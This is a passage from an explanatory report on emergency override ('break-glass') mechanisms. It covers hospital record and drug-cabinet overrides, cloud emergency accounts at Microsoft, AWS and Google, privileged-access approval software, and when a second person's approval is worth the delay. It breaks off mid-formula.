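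A hospital could keep the prompt on all employee records but remove it for people with an evident reason to open one, such as a clinician with an appointment that day. The software would have to recognise such reasons reliably, which was the difficulty at Sørlandet.

### Drug cabinets: skipping the pharmacist

An automated dispensing cabinet is a locked, computerised store of medicines, usually on the ward. Normally, a doctor prescribes a drug, a pharmacist checks the prescription, and a nurse takes the drug from the cabinet. An override lets the nurse take the drug before the pharmacist checks the prescription.

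Jung, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, reviewed 54 papers on automated dispensing cabinets. Much of the evidence favours the cabinets. In one Australian emergency department, for example, the rate of errors in selecting and preparing drugs fell from 1.96 to 0.69 per cent after they were installed. But unnecessary overriding was one of the main safety concerns, and several of the papers dealt with it.

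The review gives no general rate of overriding, and rates from different hospitals would be hard to compare because each hospital decides which drugs staff may override. The most useful figure comes from an American emergency department, where Paterson and colleagues (2022) compared when patients received overridden drugs with when the pharmacist verified the prescriptions. In about 27 per cent of cases the override saved no time, because the pharmacist had finished by the time the nurse gave the drug. In the rest, the patient got the drug before the check was complete. The researchers treated this as a sign of urgency, but it shows only that the override was faster, and some of those patients could probably have waited a few minutes.

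In the 27 per cent of cases, overriding had a drawback and no benefit, but a nurse at the cabinet usually can't identify these cases in advance because they don't know whether verification will take two minutes or twenty. If the nurse considers only the danger of delay, overriding is the safe choice. A cabinet that displayed the pharmacist's progress might therefore prevent some overrides without forbidding any.

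### The death at Vanderbilt

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to get a sedative for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. The doctor had ordered Versed, a brand name for midazolam. Vaught couldn't find it under Murphey's name, so she switched the medication cabinet to override and typed "VE". The cabinet listed midazolam under its generic name, so the search brought up vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Vaught gave it to Murphey, who died the next day.

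The Tennessee Board of Nursing revoked Vaught's licence in 2021. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and she received three years' probation. Prosecutors argued that she had missed a series of warnings, including one on the vial. Vaught admitted the mistake but said overriding was part of daily practice at the hospital, and that staff at the time could not get even a bag of fluids without it.

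Jung and colleagues cite the mix-up as a well-known example of what can follow when staff override without urgency. It also shows a limit of the deliberate extra step that break-glass designs rely on. The cabinet made Vaught confirm that she meant to override, but this did not reveal that she had taken vecuronium by mistake. Without the override, she would have been choosing from a short list of drugs that a pharmacist had verified for this patient, and a paralysing agent should not have been among them. That list would have made the error hard to commit, and the override removed it along with the pharmacist's check.

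The prosecution presumably made nurses elsewhere more careful with overrides, but it may also have made them less willing to report their own mistakes, as the American Nurses Association warned at the time. Hospitals need those reports to find out which overrides are dangerous.

### Shorter lists, longer searches and a witness

After a fatal error of this kind, the obvious remedy is to restrict access to the most dangerous drugs. Jung and colleagues describe a proposal by Taylor and colleagues (2022) to remove paralysing agents from general cabinets and limit them to staff with suitable training. Burton (2019) described similar measures for drugs such as methotrexate and fentanyl, which nurses would have to request from the central pharmacy. A pharmacist would then screen every order. This requires a second person only where a mistake could be fatal, and staff can still use the override for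 everything else. However, the occasional patient who needs one of these drugs at once would have to wait longer for it.

Taylor and colleagues also suggested making users type five letters of a drug's name and limiting the use of brand names. Either would probably have helped at Vanderbilt, because "VERSE" does not match vecuronium, and a nurse who has to search for midazolam won't type "VE". These changes add a second or two to a search and don't depend on anyone's judgement under pressure.

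Some hospitals have shortened their lists, but one American site lengthened its own. Rhodes and colleagues (2022) had pharmacists rework the override settings there, which raised the number of drugs that staff could override from 80 to 106 and cut the number of settings that specialists had to maintain from 5,600 to 541. A simpler policy may be safer even if it permits more, because staff can remember it, and another study in the review linked high override rates to confusion about which overrides were allowed. But staff could now take out 26 more drugs without going through the pharmacist, and Jung and colleagues report no figures on whether errors rose or fell as a result.

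In an earlier article, Rhodes and colleagues (2019) proposed tying each override to a medical reason. The nurse would first select the patient's problem, and the cabinet would then offer only the drugs that treat it. A nurse who selected "anxiety before a scan" would not see vecuronium. The stated reason would thus limit which drugs the nurse could get during the override, whereas the reasons in the Norwegian logs mostly went unread.

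A hospital can also require a witness, usually another nurse, to look at the drug before it leaves the cabinet. A witness on the same ward is much faster to reach than a pharmacist across the building and might well notice a wrong label. But a witness can't judge the prescription as well as a pharmacist, and a busy colleague may enter a password without looking. The equipment can also fail to enforce the rule. Jung and colleagues describe a British intensive care unit where anyone registered to open the medicine refrigerator for other drugs could also remove controlled drugs from it without a witness. None of the override studies they summarise tested how many errors a witness prevents, so the case for requiring one rests mainly on common sense.

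### Why overriding becomes a habit

Staff seem to override controls most often because a rule blocks ordinary work. Rostad argues in a thesis that care is often too unpredictable for strict access rules and that the rules should follow the course of treatment. Hystad asked a panel of users at Sørlandet about their difficulties, and the two they ranked highest were that the system recognised too few situations automatically and that the list of exceptions lacked their real reasons. The panel agreed only weakly on the order, but the logs show a similar pattern. The software treats even a secretary's weekly task of sending a record to an insurer as an exception.

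Delays also encourage overrides. Jung and colleagues cite an Australian interview study in which inconveniences such as queues at the cabinet encouraged nurses to work around the system, with overriding as the main example. In a survey at a hospital in Qatar, one of the nurses' most frequent requests was for the pharmacy to enter prescriptions faster. Many of the studies recommend more training, which can clear up confusion about the rules but won't make pharmacists respond faster.

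The warning means little to staff who see it often. Of the 17 heavy users of the exception interviewed in the Rikshospitalet study, about half called it irritating, and the other half said that one gets used to it. Some of the improvements that Sørlandet's users wanted would weaken the warning further. They asked for fewer clicks, access that lasts longer than a day, and a standard reason that would apply to every record. These requests are understandable from someone who overrides 20 times a month, but a reviewer would learn nothing from a reason that fits every case.

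Managers can always reduce the number of overrides by loosening the ordinary rule. Sørlandet did this to some extent, giving staff wider access than it had first intended, partly because they found the exceptions cumbersome. This shortens the log, but staff may be reading just as many files, some of them now without stating a reason. Rostad and Edsberg suggest the more careful approach of studying the informative reasons in the log and writing rules for the needs that recur. If secretaries regularly answer insurers, for example, the hospital can give them access only to the documents insurers ask for.

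The refund company in the earlier example would face the same pressures. If Ben and the other operators seldom answer at night, Ana's solo stop will become the normal way to halt the system during those hours, and her colleagues will come to expect the alert and ignore it. Repeated justified solo stops would then be a sign that the company needs a second person on the night shift.

It would also help to keep minor interruptions out of the emergency path. Norwegian hospitals had a separate exception for everyday needs. Staff used it far too often for anyone to review, but it probably helped keep emergency access rare enough to check case by case. In Australia, staff used the same function for unconscious patients and for patients who were at the counter and had agreed. If Ana has to use the emergency stop whenever she wants to pause refunds for a software update, her colleagues will have no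 quick way to tell a real emergency from routine maintenance.

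## How do emergency accounts for cloud systems work?

Companies that rent computing from Microsoft, Amazon or Google usually have their staff sign in through an identity provider, a central service that checks who each person is and passes the result to the cloud. If that service fails, the company's programs may keep running, but nobody can sign in to manage them. An emergency account lets administrators sign in without the identity provider. The 2004 white paper on medical devices describes the same idea, but a cloud emergency account usually lets its holder read, change or delete everything the company keeps with the cloud provider.

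### How administrators get locked out

Microsoft lists several ways to lose access to Entra ID, its directory and sign-in service. The identity provider may be down. A mobile network failure may stop administrators from receiving the calls or text messages they use as a second proof of identity. The last person with the top role, Global Administrator, may have left the company.

Multi-party approval can also cause a lockout. A company can let people hold the Global Administrator role only when they need it and only after someone approves. If the company hasn't named any approvers, the administrators who are active at the time approve requests by default. If none of them is active, nobody can approve requests and the company is locked out.

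Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends preparing separately for each kind of failure. *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* covers an identity provider that is down, a faulty or expired link between that provider and AWS, and a disruption of IAM Identity Center, AWS's own sign-in service. For the last case, one fallback AWS describes is to connect the company's identity provider directly to its AWS accounts, which works only while the identity provider is running. *Break-glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails*, about a service for running software in containers, explains that a more independent path still works when the identity provider fails because no part of it consults an external directory.

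Companies exempt emergency accounts from some normal protections because every extra check is one more thing that has to work during the emergency. For example, a rule that admits only approved company laptops will stop a thief who has only a password, but it will also stop the administrator if the service that checks the laptops breaks.

### What the three providers advise

The table compares current guidance from Microsoft, Google Cloud and AWS. AWS's guidance is spread over several documents, mainly *Break glass access* and the emergency process above.

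| | Microsoft Entra | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many | Two or more | At least two | Two to five |
| Power | Permanent Global Administrator | Can enter every account in the organisation | Super admin |
| Where the credentials are | Fireproof safes in separate places | Password and hardware key often with different people | Vaults in several offices, with keys and passwords apart |
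| Rules the account escapes | The customer's own access policies that block or restrict sign-in | The identity provider, and the organisation-wide limits on member accounts | Single sign-on; at least one user also escapes access policies |
| Second factor | Passkey or certificate | Hardware device | Physical security keys, at least two per user |
| Alert | Email, text or call after a scheduled search of the sign-in log | Notice triggered by a login or other activity | Email to the security team, on an hourly threshold |
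| Tests | At least every 90 days | Periodically | No set interval for the emergency users |

Google Cloud recommends storing emergency account passwords physically and advises against relying on a software password manager. AWS instead recommends a secure company credential vault for the emergency account's most powerful password. In its guidance on root users, AWS also warns against keeping that password in a tool that runs on the same AWS account, because anyone who forgot the password could no longer open the tool. Physical storage seems safer against lockouts because a safe doesn't need a working sign-in service, but it is slow to reach at night.

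Microsoft and AWS also differ on who should hold an emergency account. Microsoft mainly recommends that the account belong to no individual, so that any authorised administrator can use it. As an alternative, it allows a separate emergency account for each administrator, which makes people more accountable and lets them work remotely. AWS prefers to assign each emergency user to one person, because its activity log, CloudTrail, then shows who signed in. With a shared login, the company has to check the vault's records to find out who took the password, and if two people took it on the same night, those records may not show which of them signed in.

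Google Cloud advises against changing these passwords automatically. A program that can reset a super admin's password must itself have super-admin power, which would make it a target for attackers.

The ways to recover a lost credential need as much protection as the credential itself. According to AWS, someone with access to both the email inbox and the phone number registered for a root user could reset its password, so different groups should control them. Locking a security key in a safe adds little protection if one office manager controls both the inbox and the phone number.

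### Second factors became compulsory

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone or a physical key. Emergency accounts were once commonly exempt from it. *Create and manage emergency access accounts*, an older Microsoft training text, told customers to exclude these accounts from a general MFA requirement for administrators and set up a different mechanism instead.

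Microsoft now requires multifactor authentication (MFA) even for emergency accounts, and customers can't opt out. According to Microsoft, compulsory MFA began in October 2024 for its main administration websites and in October 2025 for changes made through command-line tools and programming interfaces. Microsoft's *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication* reports that enforcement on the Azure website reached every customer in March 2025. Customers could postpone the October 2025 stage until 1 July 2026 at the latest.

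Microsoft still tells customers to exclude emergency accounts from their Conditional Access policies, which set sign-in conditions such as using an approved device. The exclusion no longer removes the need for a second factor, because Microsoft enforces that separately. Microsoft recommends a passkey, a cryptographic credential that can be stored on a small physical key and needs no phone signal. Customers can ask support to lift the second stage temporarily, but only a Global Administrator can make the request, so this doesn't help a company whose Global Administrators are all locked out.

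AWS (2025) extended its own second-factor requirement in stages. It began in May 2024 with the root user of the management account, which controls a customer's other AWS accounts. Standalone accounts followed in June 2024, and member accounts, the ones under a management account, in June 2025. Users may wait up to 35 days after they first try to sign in to the console before registering a second factor.

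Google has moved more slowly. Under its current timetable, Google Cloud will require a second factor from 20 October 2026 at the earliest for business accounts that sign in with a Google password, if the organisation existed before August 2026. The date in an earlier timetable was 15 September. Organisations can take a 90-day extension, which could run into January 2027, or opt out. Google Cloud originally planned to require a second factor by the end of 2025 for staff who sign in through an outside identity provider, but it now gives no date.

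An emergency user at Google is a super admin who signs in directly, so Google's separate, stricter second-factor requirement for administrators matters more than the general one. *About 2SV enforcement for admins* says that administrators subject to the stricter requirement can't bypass it, and that the only solution for those who can't enable a second factor is to lose their administrator rights. Google is still introducing this requirement gradually, but emergency users may need a second factor even if their company opts out of the general requirement.

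### Fewer root accounts at Amazon

A root account, which AWS calls the root user, has full power over a cloud customer's resources. In AWS, an "account" is a container for resources, and a large company may have hundreds. Each account traditionally came with its own root user and password.

A few tasks need the root user's power. AWS says that if the only administrator accidentally removes their own permissions, the root user can restore them. The root user can also repair a storage policy that locks everyone out, or close a standalone account. Companies therefore had to protect many powerful passwords that they rarely used.

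Since November 2024, organisations that use AWS have been able to delete the root credentials of their member accounts from one central place. New member accounts start without root credentials. When an account needs one of the common tasks that require root access, an authorised administrator can open a temporary session. According to AWS, the session lasts at most 15 minutes and allows only that task, such as unlocking a storage policy. The organisation's other restrictions still apply during the session.

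This override is much narrower than an emergency account. It suits problems that AWS foresaw, and a company could design a stop order in the same way, using a short-lived credential that can halt one named system but can't read its data. The management account's root user must still exist. There are fewer passwords to steal, but the management account is now even more valuable to a thief.

### One use, from failed sign-in to changed credential

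Suppose the refund company from the earlier examples runs its software on AWS. Its identity provider goes down for four hours, and during that time a surge of customers overloads the system. Ana needs to raise the limit on how many servers it may start. AWS uses the same kind of outage and the same repair to illustrate its procedure, which in Ana's case would go roughly like this:

| Step | Who acts |
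|---|---|
| Ana's normal sign-in fails | Ana alone |
| An identity administrator finds the main and standby identity providers down and declares an emergency | A second person |
| Ana requests emergency access, and a colleague or manager approves | Ana and a second person |
| Ana gets her emergency password and security device | Ana alone, unless different people hold them |
| She signs in to an AWS account kept only for emergencies, then switches to a prepared role in the production account | Ana alone |
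| She raises the server limit and signs out | Ana alone |
| Others compare the log with her request | Reviewers |
| The company changes her password and puts the device back | An administrator, with a witness if the company wants one |

The written procedure requires Ana to wait for approval, but her password would work without it because the sign-in page doesn't check whether anyone has approved her request. If she can get the password before anyone approves, the second person is required only by a company rule that the system doesn't enforce. The next section discusses whether emergency access should require a second person.

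The prepared role limits what Ana can do. AWS advises the company to create the role beforehand because the service for creating roles may itself be unavailable in an emergency. AWS also recommends a specific process for each type of failure, partly so that staff are less tempted to use a general one for everything. It mentions staff who take the emergency route because changing a system directly is easier than submitting the change for the usual checks.

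Security staff should hear about the login while Ana is still working. It seems safer to alert them to every login and state in the message whether an emergency is open. One of AWS's suggestions is to notify them when activity happens outside an emergency that the company has already recorded. This reduces alerts, but a thief who signed in during the same outage might not trigger one. The extra messages from alerting on every login would be few, since these accounts should lie unused for months.

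Afterwards, Microsoft recommends that a review team decide whether the use was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and then check each action in the logs. Ana's company would also need to replace any password she had read, as in the clean-up step of the 2004 white paper. The providers' advice on changing credentials deals more with schedules and departing staff than with changes after use. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*, for example, recommends changing them every 90 days and immediately after personnel changes. If the account uses a passkey on a physical key, Ana has no secret to remember, so locking the key away again may be enough. Somebody should still check that she didn't register a second key or her own phone.

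### Drills

An account that nobody uses can stop working without anyone noticing. The same Microsoft guidance warns that a company may discover during a crisis that the credentials have expired, the account is disabled or the alert doesn't work. Microsoft therefore recommends a drill at least every 90 days and after staff changes. In the drill, authorised staff sign in, carry out an administrative task and confirm that the alert fires. They also update the list of people who may use the account and check that nobody has linked it to a personal phone. If the second factor needs a network, the device should have two ways to connect that won't fail together, such as office Wi-Fi and a mobile network.

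Microsoft tells companies to warn their security-monitoring staff before a drill. This prevents a false alarm, but the drill then doesn't test how those staff would react to an unexpected login. To test that, a company could occasionally run an unannounced drill, with a manager ready to call it off. AWS recommends giving the people who receive root-user alerts written instructions that explain how to check whether a login was expected and whom to call if it wasn't.

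### Can the user switch off the alarm?

In many set-ups, someone with an emergency account could disable the alert that reports its use. Microsoft's instructions for the alert send the sign-in logs to a workspace in Azure, its cloud platform, where a rule searches them at regular intervals for the emergency accounts. The workspace and the rule are ordinary Azure resources, which a Global Administrator doesn't automatically control. But Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes how an attacker with that role took control of all of a company's Azure subscriptions, starting with a single operation. Someone with an emergency account could do the same and then delete the alert rule or the stored logs.

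If the alert rule searches the log every 15 minutes, a thief who signs in to the emergency account has at most 15 minutes to remove the rule before the next search. The thief can't withdraw an alert that has already reached somebody's phone. The first alert is therefore fairly dependable if the search runs often, but the company shouldn't count on a second alert or on having a complete log for the review.

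AWS recommends storing the activity logs in a separate account, which protects them from someone who controls only the account where the emergency happened. But organisation-wide restrictions don't apply to the management account, and AWS recommends giving that account's break-glass users a role in every account in the organisation. If that includes the log account, the role needs limits there, or an emergency user could tamper with the logs. Even then, an administrator of the management account might be able to remove the limits. At Google, the reporting rule that sends the alert is in the console that super admins manage, so an emergency user could presumably edit it.

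A copy of the alerts and logs stored with another provider, where the emergency account has no power, would be harder to delete. Storage that nobody can alter for a fixed period also helps. The attacker in Microsoft's case removed some of the protections on stored data, but others kept part of it from being deleted.

The account can also do much more than the repair requires. Ana's prepared role could be limited to changing server numbers, but a Global Administrator or super admin who signs in to fix a broken identity provider can also create new administrators. Those new accounts will still work after the company changes the emergency password, so reviewers need to look for them first.

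### Two thefts of full administrative power

Neither of these attacks is known to have involved an emergency account, but the attackers used the same kind of power.

In the first, Microsoft investigated a criminal group it calls Storm-0501, which had already broken into a large company's internal network. The group tried to sign in to the cloud as several privileged users, but MFA and the company's access policies blocked it. It then found a Global Administrator account that didn't belong to a person and had no second factor registered. Because the account's password came from the internal network, the group could reset it there and then register its own second factor. It copied large amounts of data, deleted much of the original data and the backups, and demanded a ransom over Microsoft Teams.

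An emergency account set up as Microsoft advises would have resisted this method because its password would not have come from the internal network and its second factor would already have been registered. It would have been weaker in one respect, because emergency accounts are exempt from the access policies that made the group move between several machines before finding one that was accepted. The account's physical key has to make up for this exemption.

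An alert limited to the designated emergency accounts would have missed this login, but one covering every Global Administrator would probably have fired. The failed attempts on other privileged accounts were an earlier warning. Microsoft doesn't give the time between the login and the deletions, but the group first had to find and copy the valuable data, so a prompt response might have saved at least the backups.

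The second attack was probably too fast for that. On 11 March 2026 attackers hit the Microsoft systems of Stryker, an American maker of medical technology. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, warned other organisations a week later. According to ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems*, a preliminary analysis found that the attackers had taken over administrative accounts and created new Global Administrators. They then used Intune, Microsoft's tool for managing company devices, to erase devices remotely. Investigators found no malware. The security company SOCRadar cites a report by the news site BleepingComputer, whose source said the attackers wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC. Stryker had not confirmed the full sequence.

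At a steady pace, that is about 440 devices a minute. If an alert had fired at the first wipe and someone had stopped the attack half an hour later, more than 13,000 devices would already have been wiped. The wiping also took place between one and four in the morning on the US East Coast. An alert about the new Global Administrator might have come early enough, depending on how long the attackers waited before using the account. But Microsoft's sample alert covers only the emergency accounts that the customer lists, so it would not have fired for a newly created administrator.

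CISA's advice afterwards included requiring a second administrator to approve device wipes and other high-risk actions, ExecutiveGov reported. That would stop a thief with one ordinary administrator's credentials. But a thief who can create administrator accounts might be able to give the second approval too, unless creating an account also requires two people.

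## Should the emergency path itself need a second person?

In the AWS example, Ana's emergency password worked whether or not a colleague had approved her request. A company can prevent this with privileged-access management software, which stores, lends, records and withdraws powerful credentials, and can hold the password until someone approves the request. Several of these products also have an emergency setting that skips the approval, and security engineers disagree about whether one person should ever have that much power alone.

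### How the software lends a password

In Safeguard, a product of the security company One Identity, a loan goes through the steps below. The last column shows what changes when Ana ticks a box marked "Emergency Access".

| Step | Ordinary request | Emergency request |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Ana picks an account and, if the company requires it, gives a reason or ticket number | The same, and she ticks the box |
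| Approval | The required number of approvers agree | Nobody has to agree |
| Release | The software shows her the password or opens a session for her | The same, even if a colleague is already using the account |
| Recording | The software records the session if the company has switched this on | The same |
| Expiry | Her access ends when she returns the password or her time runs out | The same |
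| Password change | The software changes the password after she returns it, if the policy says so | The same |
| Review | Someone reviews the request if the company requires it | The same |

For ordinary requests, the company can name several groups of approvers and require a set number of approvals from each, such as two from operations and one from security. Emergency access overrides all these requirements, according to One Identity's guide for administrators. Ana must still be on the policy's list of users and meet its other conditions.

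Emergency access removes the approval step without automatically adding the safeguards that usually replace it. According to the same guide, the emergency alert is optional, and by default reviews are off and access lasts seven days. If a company switched on emergency access and changed nothing else, Ana could keep the password for a week without anyone being alerted, although the activity log would show what she had done. A company that sets up the alert also has to keep its list of email addresses current. One Identity warns that the software doesn't update the list, so a manager whose address has changed won't receive the alert.

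An approver can still deny a request that the software has approved automatically. This cuts Ana off from the vault, but if she has already copied the password, she can use it until the software changes it. One Identity says this change is on by default for password requests. It seems safer to have the software open the session for her, because she doesn't need to see the password and the company can set the session to end when her time runs out. Some products don't end the session. Okta's *Checkout* explains that Okta's software only changes the password at expiry, so a user who is already signed in may be able to stay signed in.

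Some emergency access still requires a second person. NetIQ's *Emergency Access Requests* uses the term for access for which no rule exists, and an administrator must approve it. In Infor's *Creating an SAP*, by contrast, the request completes automatically and the software records it as "self-approved". An organisation can also require a second person through its own policy. Fordham University's *Emergency Access via Privileged Access Management Policy* requires the security team to confirm that there is an emergency before it opens the vault.

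### SAP's firefighters

SAP, whose accounting software many large companies use, has a second person approve emergency access in advance. An accountant might need one of its emergency accounts, called firefighter IDs, to correct last quarter's financial documents urgently. Under SAP's *Preparing Emergency Access Management*, each ID has an owner, who approves the people who may use it, and a controller, who checks what they did. Once the owner has approved the accountant for a range of dates, the accountant can open a session at any time within those dates by giving a reason code, without needing anyone else to be available.

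This arrangement also works well during outages. If the central SAP system that manages emergency access is down, firefighters can start a session directly on the system they need to repair, because the owner has already approved them. But the owner gave that approval without knowing what they would do. If it lasts a whole year, an approval given in January also covers whatever the accountant does in November.

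The owner's check can also be missing. Administrators can assign a firefighter ID without approval, and an ID's owner can also be one of its firefighters, as the title of SAP's *Firefighter ID Owners can be assigned as Firefighter for the same ID* indicates. SAP's design protects the separate reviewer more firmly than the separate approver, because the controller can't be a firefighter for the same ID. According to SAP's *Monitoring the Emergency Access Session*, if the company has set up the necessary logs, the controller can see the old and new values of each changed field, such as a supplier's phone number, after each session.

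### Google's rule and its one exception

Even in an emergency, Google does not let anyone access its "foundational" services, the ones most critical to security, without another authorised person's approval (Google, 2024). Engineers don't permanently hold the roles that control these services. They must request temporary membership, usually for less than a day, and a colleague must approve it. If a service is sensitive enough, the request must also refer to an ongoing emergency.

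Google prefers engineers to work through what it calls a safe proxy, a program that runs only a fixed set of commands. An engineer can use it alone to check how busy a machine is, but needs a second person for risky commands. Google's examples include deleting data and shutting down a service, so it doesn't assume that one person can safely stop something alone.

The exception is a lockout, when one engineer may open a direct connection to a machine, with full control over it. Google creates the keys for these connections through a separate process that auditors can check, stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and logs a full transcript of each session.

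In *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, Google engineers Beekley and Bird (2022) describe how a second person approves emergency commands on their team, which runs security services. If the automatic systems fail to move traffic away from a region that is having problems, an engineer sends a teammate the exact command and the reason for it. If the teammate agrees, the engineer may run that command once. Beekley said in a talk that this "takes a minute", which is an estimate rather than a measurement and assumes that a teammate is at a keyboard.

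The team allows an engineer to break the glass alone only when all of these conditions hold:

- An incident needs an immediate change.
- The usual tools can't make the change or aren't working.
- The approval system isn't working either.
- The engineer is someone who should have access to the thing being changed.

The list doesn't include a colleague being asleep. Google can presumably always find another engineer who is awake, but a company with five operators can't always do so. Beekley and Bird report that peer-approved manual changes fell by half after their team began to enforce the policy. This shows that engineers relied less on manual changes, but not whether the second person prevented any harm.

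Google is more lenient about releasing new software. Normally, a second engineer must review code before it runs. According to Google, a developer can bypass this check in an emergency by setting a flag and giving a justification, which triggers a notification to the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google says its priority is to restore the service as quickly as possible. The stricter rule presumably still applies to foundational services.

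Barrett and colleagues, whose book was cited earlier on multi-party approval, explain why a second person's approval can itself be the emergency route. Nobody can prepare a tool for every crisis, but a colleague can approve an engineer's request to join a group with broad powers, which allows unplanned actions. This may be faster than the normal process, because the approved engineer can skip the code-review system. If the authorisation system has failed completely, however, they recommend a bypass with few users, close monitoring, regular tests and sometimes set locations, but no second approver. Under both their advice and Google's policy, the second person therefore seems to be dropped only when the system for requesting approval has failed.

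### Three people for one key at Oracle

Oracle reaches a different conclusion about the same kind of failure. In its design for customers of its cloud, a break-glass service holds a powerful key and normally uses it on the staff's behalf. If that service is down, three people have to work together:

1. They meet in a "war room", which may be an online one. One of them runs a secure computer that holds the file containing the key.
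2. A second person enters the password that opens the file and takes out the key, which is still encrypted.
3. A third person enters another password, which decrypts the key.
4. The three use the key together to make the repair.
5. They create a new key to replace the one they used.

Oracle requires more people during a lockout than it normally does, whereas Google requires fewer. With Oracle's design, a company can require a second person even when its approval system is down, because the encryption enforces the rule without a server. Oracle says a company could even use this method as its whole break-glass system.

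The design is slow, however, because all three people must be present. In the earlier invented example, each person had a 30 per cent chance of answering within ten minutes at night. The chance of all three answering in time would be only 2.7 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for any three of five. If the company trained two people for each of the three jobs, the chance would rise to 13 per cent. Those odds may be acceptable for a repair that can wait until morning.

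The protection is also somewhat weaker than a three-person requirement suggests. The two password holders could decrypt the key without the third person if they had a copy of the file, and Oracle recommends keeping a backup. Once the key is decrypted, whoever runs the computer could copy it, so the company would have to cancel the old key with the cloud provider as well as put a new one in the file.

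### Does emergency access cause emergencies?

Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025), in *The Data Enclave Advantage*, argue that permanent emergency access often contributes to the incidents it is meant to solve. A thief could exploit such an account at any time, even though its owner may need it for only an hour. They propose emergency accounts that have no access by default and can only request it. Several people would have to approve each request, the access would expire automatically after a short time, and the security team would be alerted immediately.

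Bistolfi and colleagues' main example is a breach at Microsoft. The attackers got into an old test account that had access to an application with elevated permissions, and through it they reached company mailboxes. The paper says this account had "exactly this type of elevated access", but by its own description this was a forgotten test account, not one kept for emergencies. The breach is good evidence that unused access is dangerous, but weak evidence that break-glass accounts cause breaches. Two of the paper's three authors work for AlienGiraffe AI, and the paper promotes temporary access to data as the remedy.

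The proposal combines two measures that a company could adopt separately. Removing the account's permanent power would limit what a thief could do with a stolen password, even if one person could still activate that power alone. Requiring several approvers would prevent one person from doing so. Both measures need a working service to grant the power, so in a lockout that took the service down, the company would still need something like Google's offline keys or Oracle's encrypted file.

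### The case for acting alone

The simplest argument for letting one person act alone is that nobody else may answer. If Ana has four colleagues and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of answering within ten minutes, at least one will answer in that time in 76 per cent of emergencies. In the other 24 per cent, a two-person rule would leave her waiting longer. The company could keep the rule and reduce this risk by paying a second operator to be on call every night.

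Even a prompt answer may come too late. At the pace of the Stryker attack, an administrator who waited one minute for permission to disable the attackers' account would have lost another 440 devices. This is presumably why the older NIST text preserved by Tenable exempts urgent safety actions. A company could still follow the advice CISA issued after that attack by requiring two people to wipe devices but only one to disable an account.

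### How long is a second opinion worth waiting for?

A rough calculation shows why the answer depends on the action. Suppose that:

- *p* is the chance that a request is bad, because of a mistake, a dishonest employee or a stolen credential.
- *r* is the chance that the approver catches a bad request.
- *D* is the damage that a bad request would do.
- *h* is the harm the emergency does each minute.
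- *t* is the number of minutes the approval takes.

The second approval prevents *p* × *r* × *D* of damage on average, and waiting for it causes *h* × *t* of damage. Requiring it is worthwhile as long as *t* is less than *p* × *r* × *D* / *h*.

Suppose an outage costs the refund company $2,000 a minute and 1 per cent of emergency requests are bad. Ana could try restarting one server, which would do $20,000 of damage if it were a mistake, or overwrite the live database with a backup, which could do $50 million. The table gives the longest wait for a second person's approval that would be justified in each case.

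| Action | Approver catches half of bad requests | Approver catches 2% of bad requests |
|---|---|---|
| Restart one server | 3 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Overwrite the database | 125 minutes | 5 minutes |

The figures are invented, but the differences are large enough that the general result doesn't depend on exact values. Even Google's one-minute approval is too slow for the restart. For the database, spending up to two hours to find a careful colleague would be reasonable, and perhaps even gathering Oracle's three people.

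The calculation doesn't account for thieves looking for the route with the fewest checks, which changes the chance of a bad request. If restarting a server needs one person and overwriting the database needs two, most of the bad requests may be for restarts. This is tolerable as long as a restart can do little damage, so a company should very narrowly define the actions that one person may take. A general administrator's password with an emergency box is too broad, since Ana could use it to restart the server or to delete everything on it.

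Limits on an account may also be looser than they sound. Commvault's *Break-glass account* describes an emergency account for backup software that can only change sign-in settings and manage users. But someone who can manage users may be able to create a new administrator account or take over an existing one.

A lockout is the hardest case, because the repair may require very broad power while the approval system is down. Google accepts the risk of one person acting alone, and Oracle accepts the delay of gathering three. Oracle's choice looks better for a company whose services keep running while administrators are locked out, because each minute of delay then does little harm, but Google's looks better if the lockout is stopping the service.

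### Can the approver say no?

The gap between the table's last two columns depends entirely on the approver. Barrett and colleagues warn about engineers who don't dare to refuse a manager, and that problem is worse in an emergency. A colleague who is woken at three in the morning and told that the company is losing $2,000 a minute has little time to think and will probably take the blame for any delay. A thief who has stolen Ana's credential can put the same pressure on the approver by making the same claim.

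Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer a doubtful approval to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent check some or all approvals. Either would let an approver who felt pressured report it, though only after the action. They also recommend asking the approver to agree to one specific action instead of broad access. An approver can easily judge "restart server 12" but has to guess what Ana will do when asked to "give Ana administrator access for an hour."

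The approver also needs evidence besides the requester's word. If each request must cite an open incident, as Google requires for its most sensitive services, the approver can look it up. One Identity's software can check the ticket number against the customer's ticket system. These checks catch a thief who makes up an emergency, but not one who acts during a real outage or can open a ticket.

Even a careful approver can't stop an attacker who controls both people's computers. For very risky operations, Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that the requester also confirm the action on a specially secured phone, which the attacker would need too. The phone doesn't protect against a dishonest employee, who would confirm the request, so they recommend combining it with approval by a second person.

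If approvers have agreed to every request for two years, a company can't tell from the log alone whether the requests were all good or nobody read them. It could find out by occasionally sending a request that a careful colleague ought to refuse, such as a disabled command aimed at the wrong server.

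## Do alerts and later review deter or catch misuse?

When one person overrides a control alone, alerts and later reviews may deter misuse, and a reviewer who finds misuse can stop it from continuing. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals and concerns staff who snooped in patient records, often without using an override.

### When misuse doesn't pay

Suppose an employee is tempted to use an override to read a neighbour's medical file. Misuse doesn't pay when

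*chance of review × chance that the reviewer recognises the misuse × penalty > gain*

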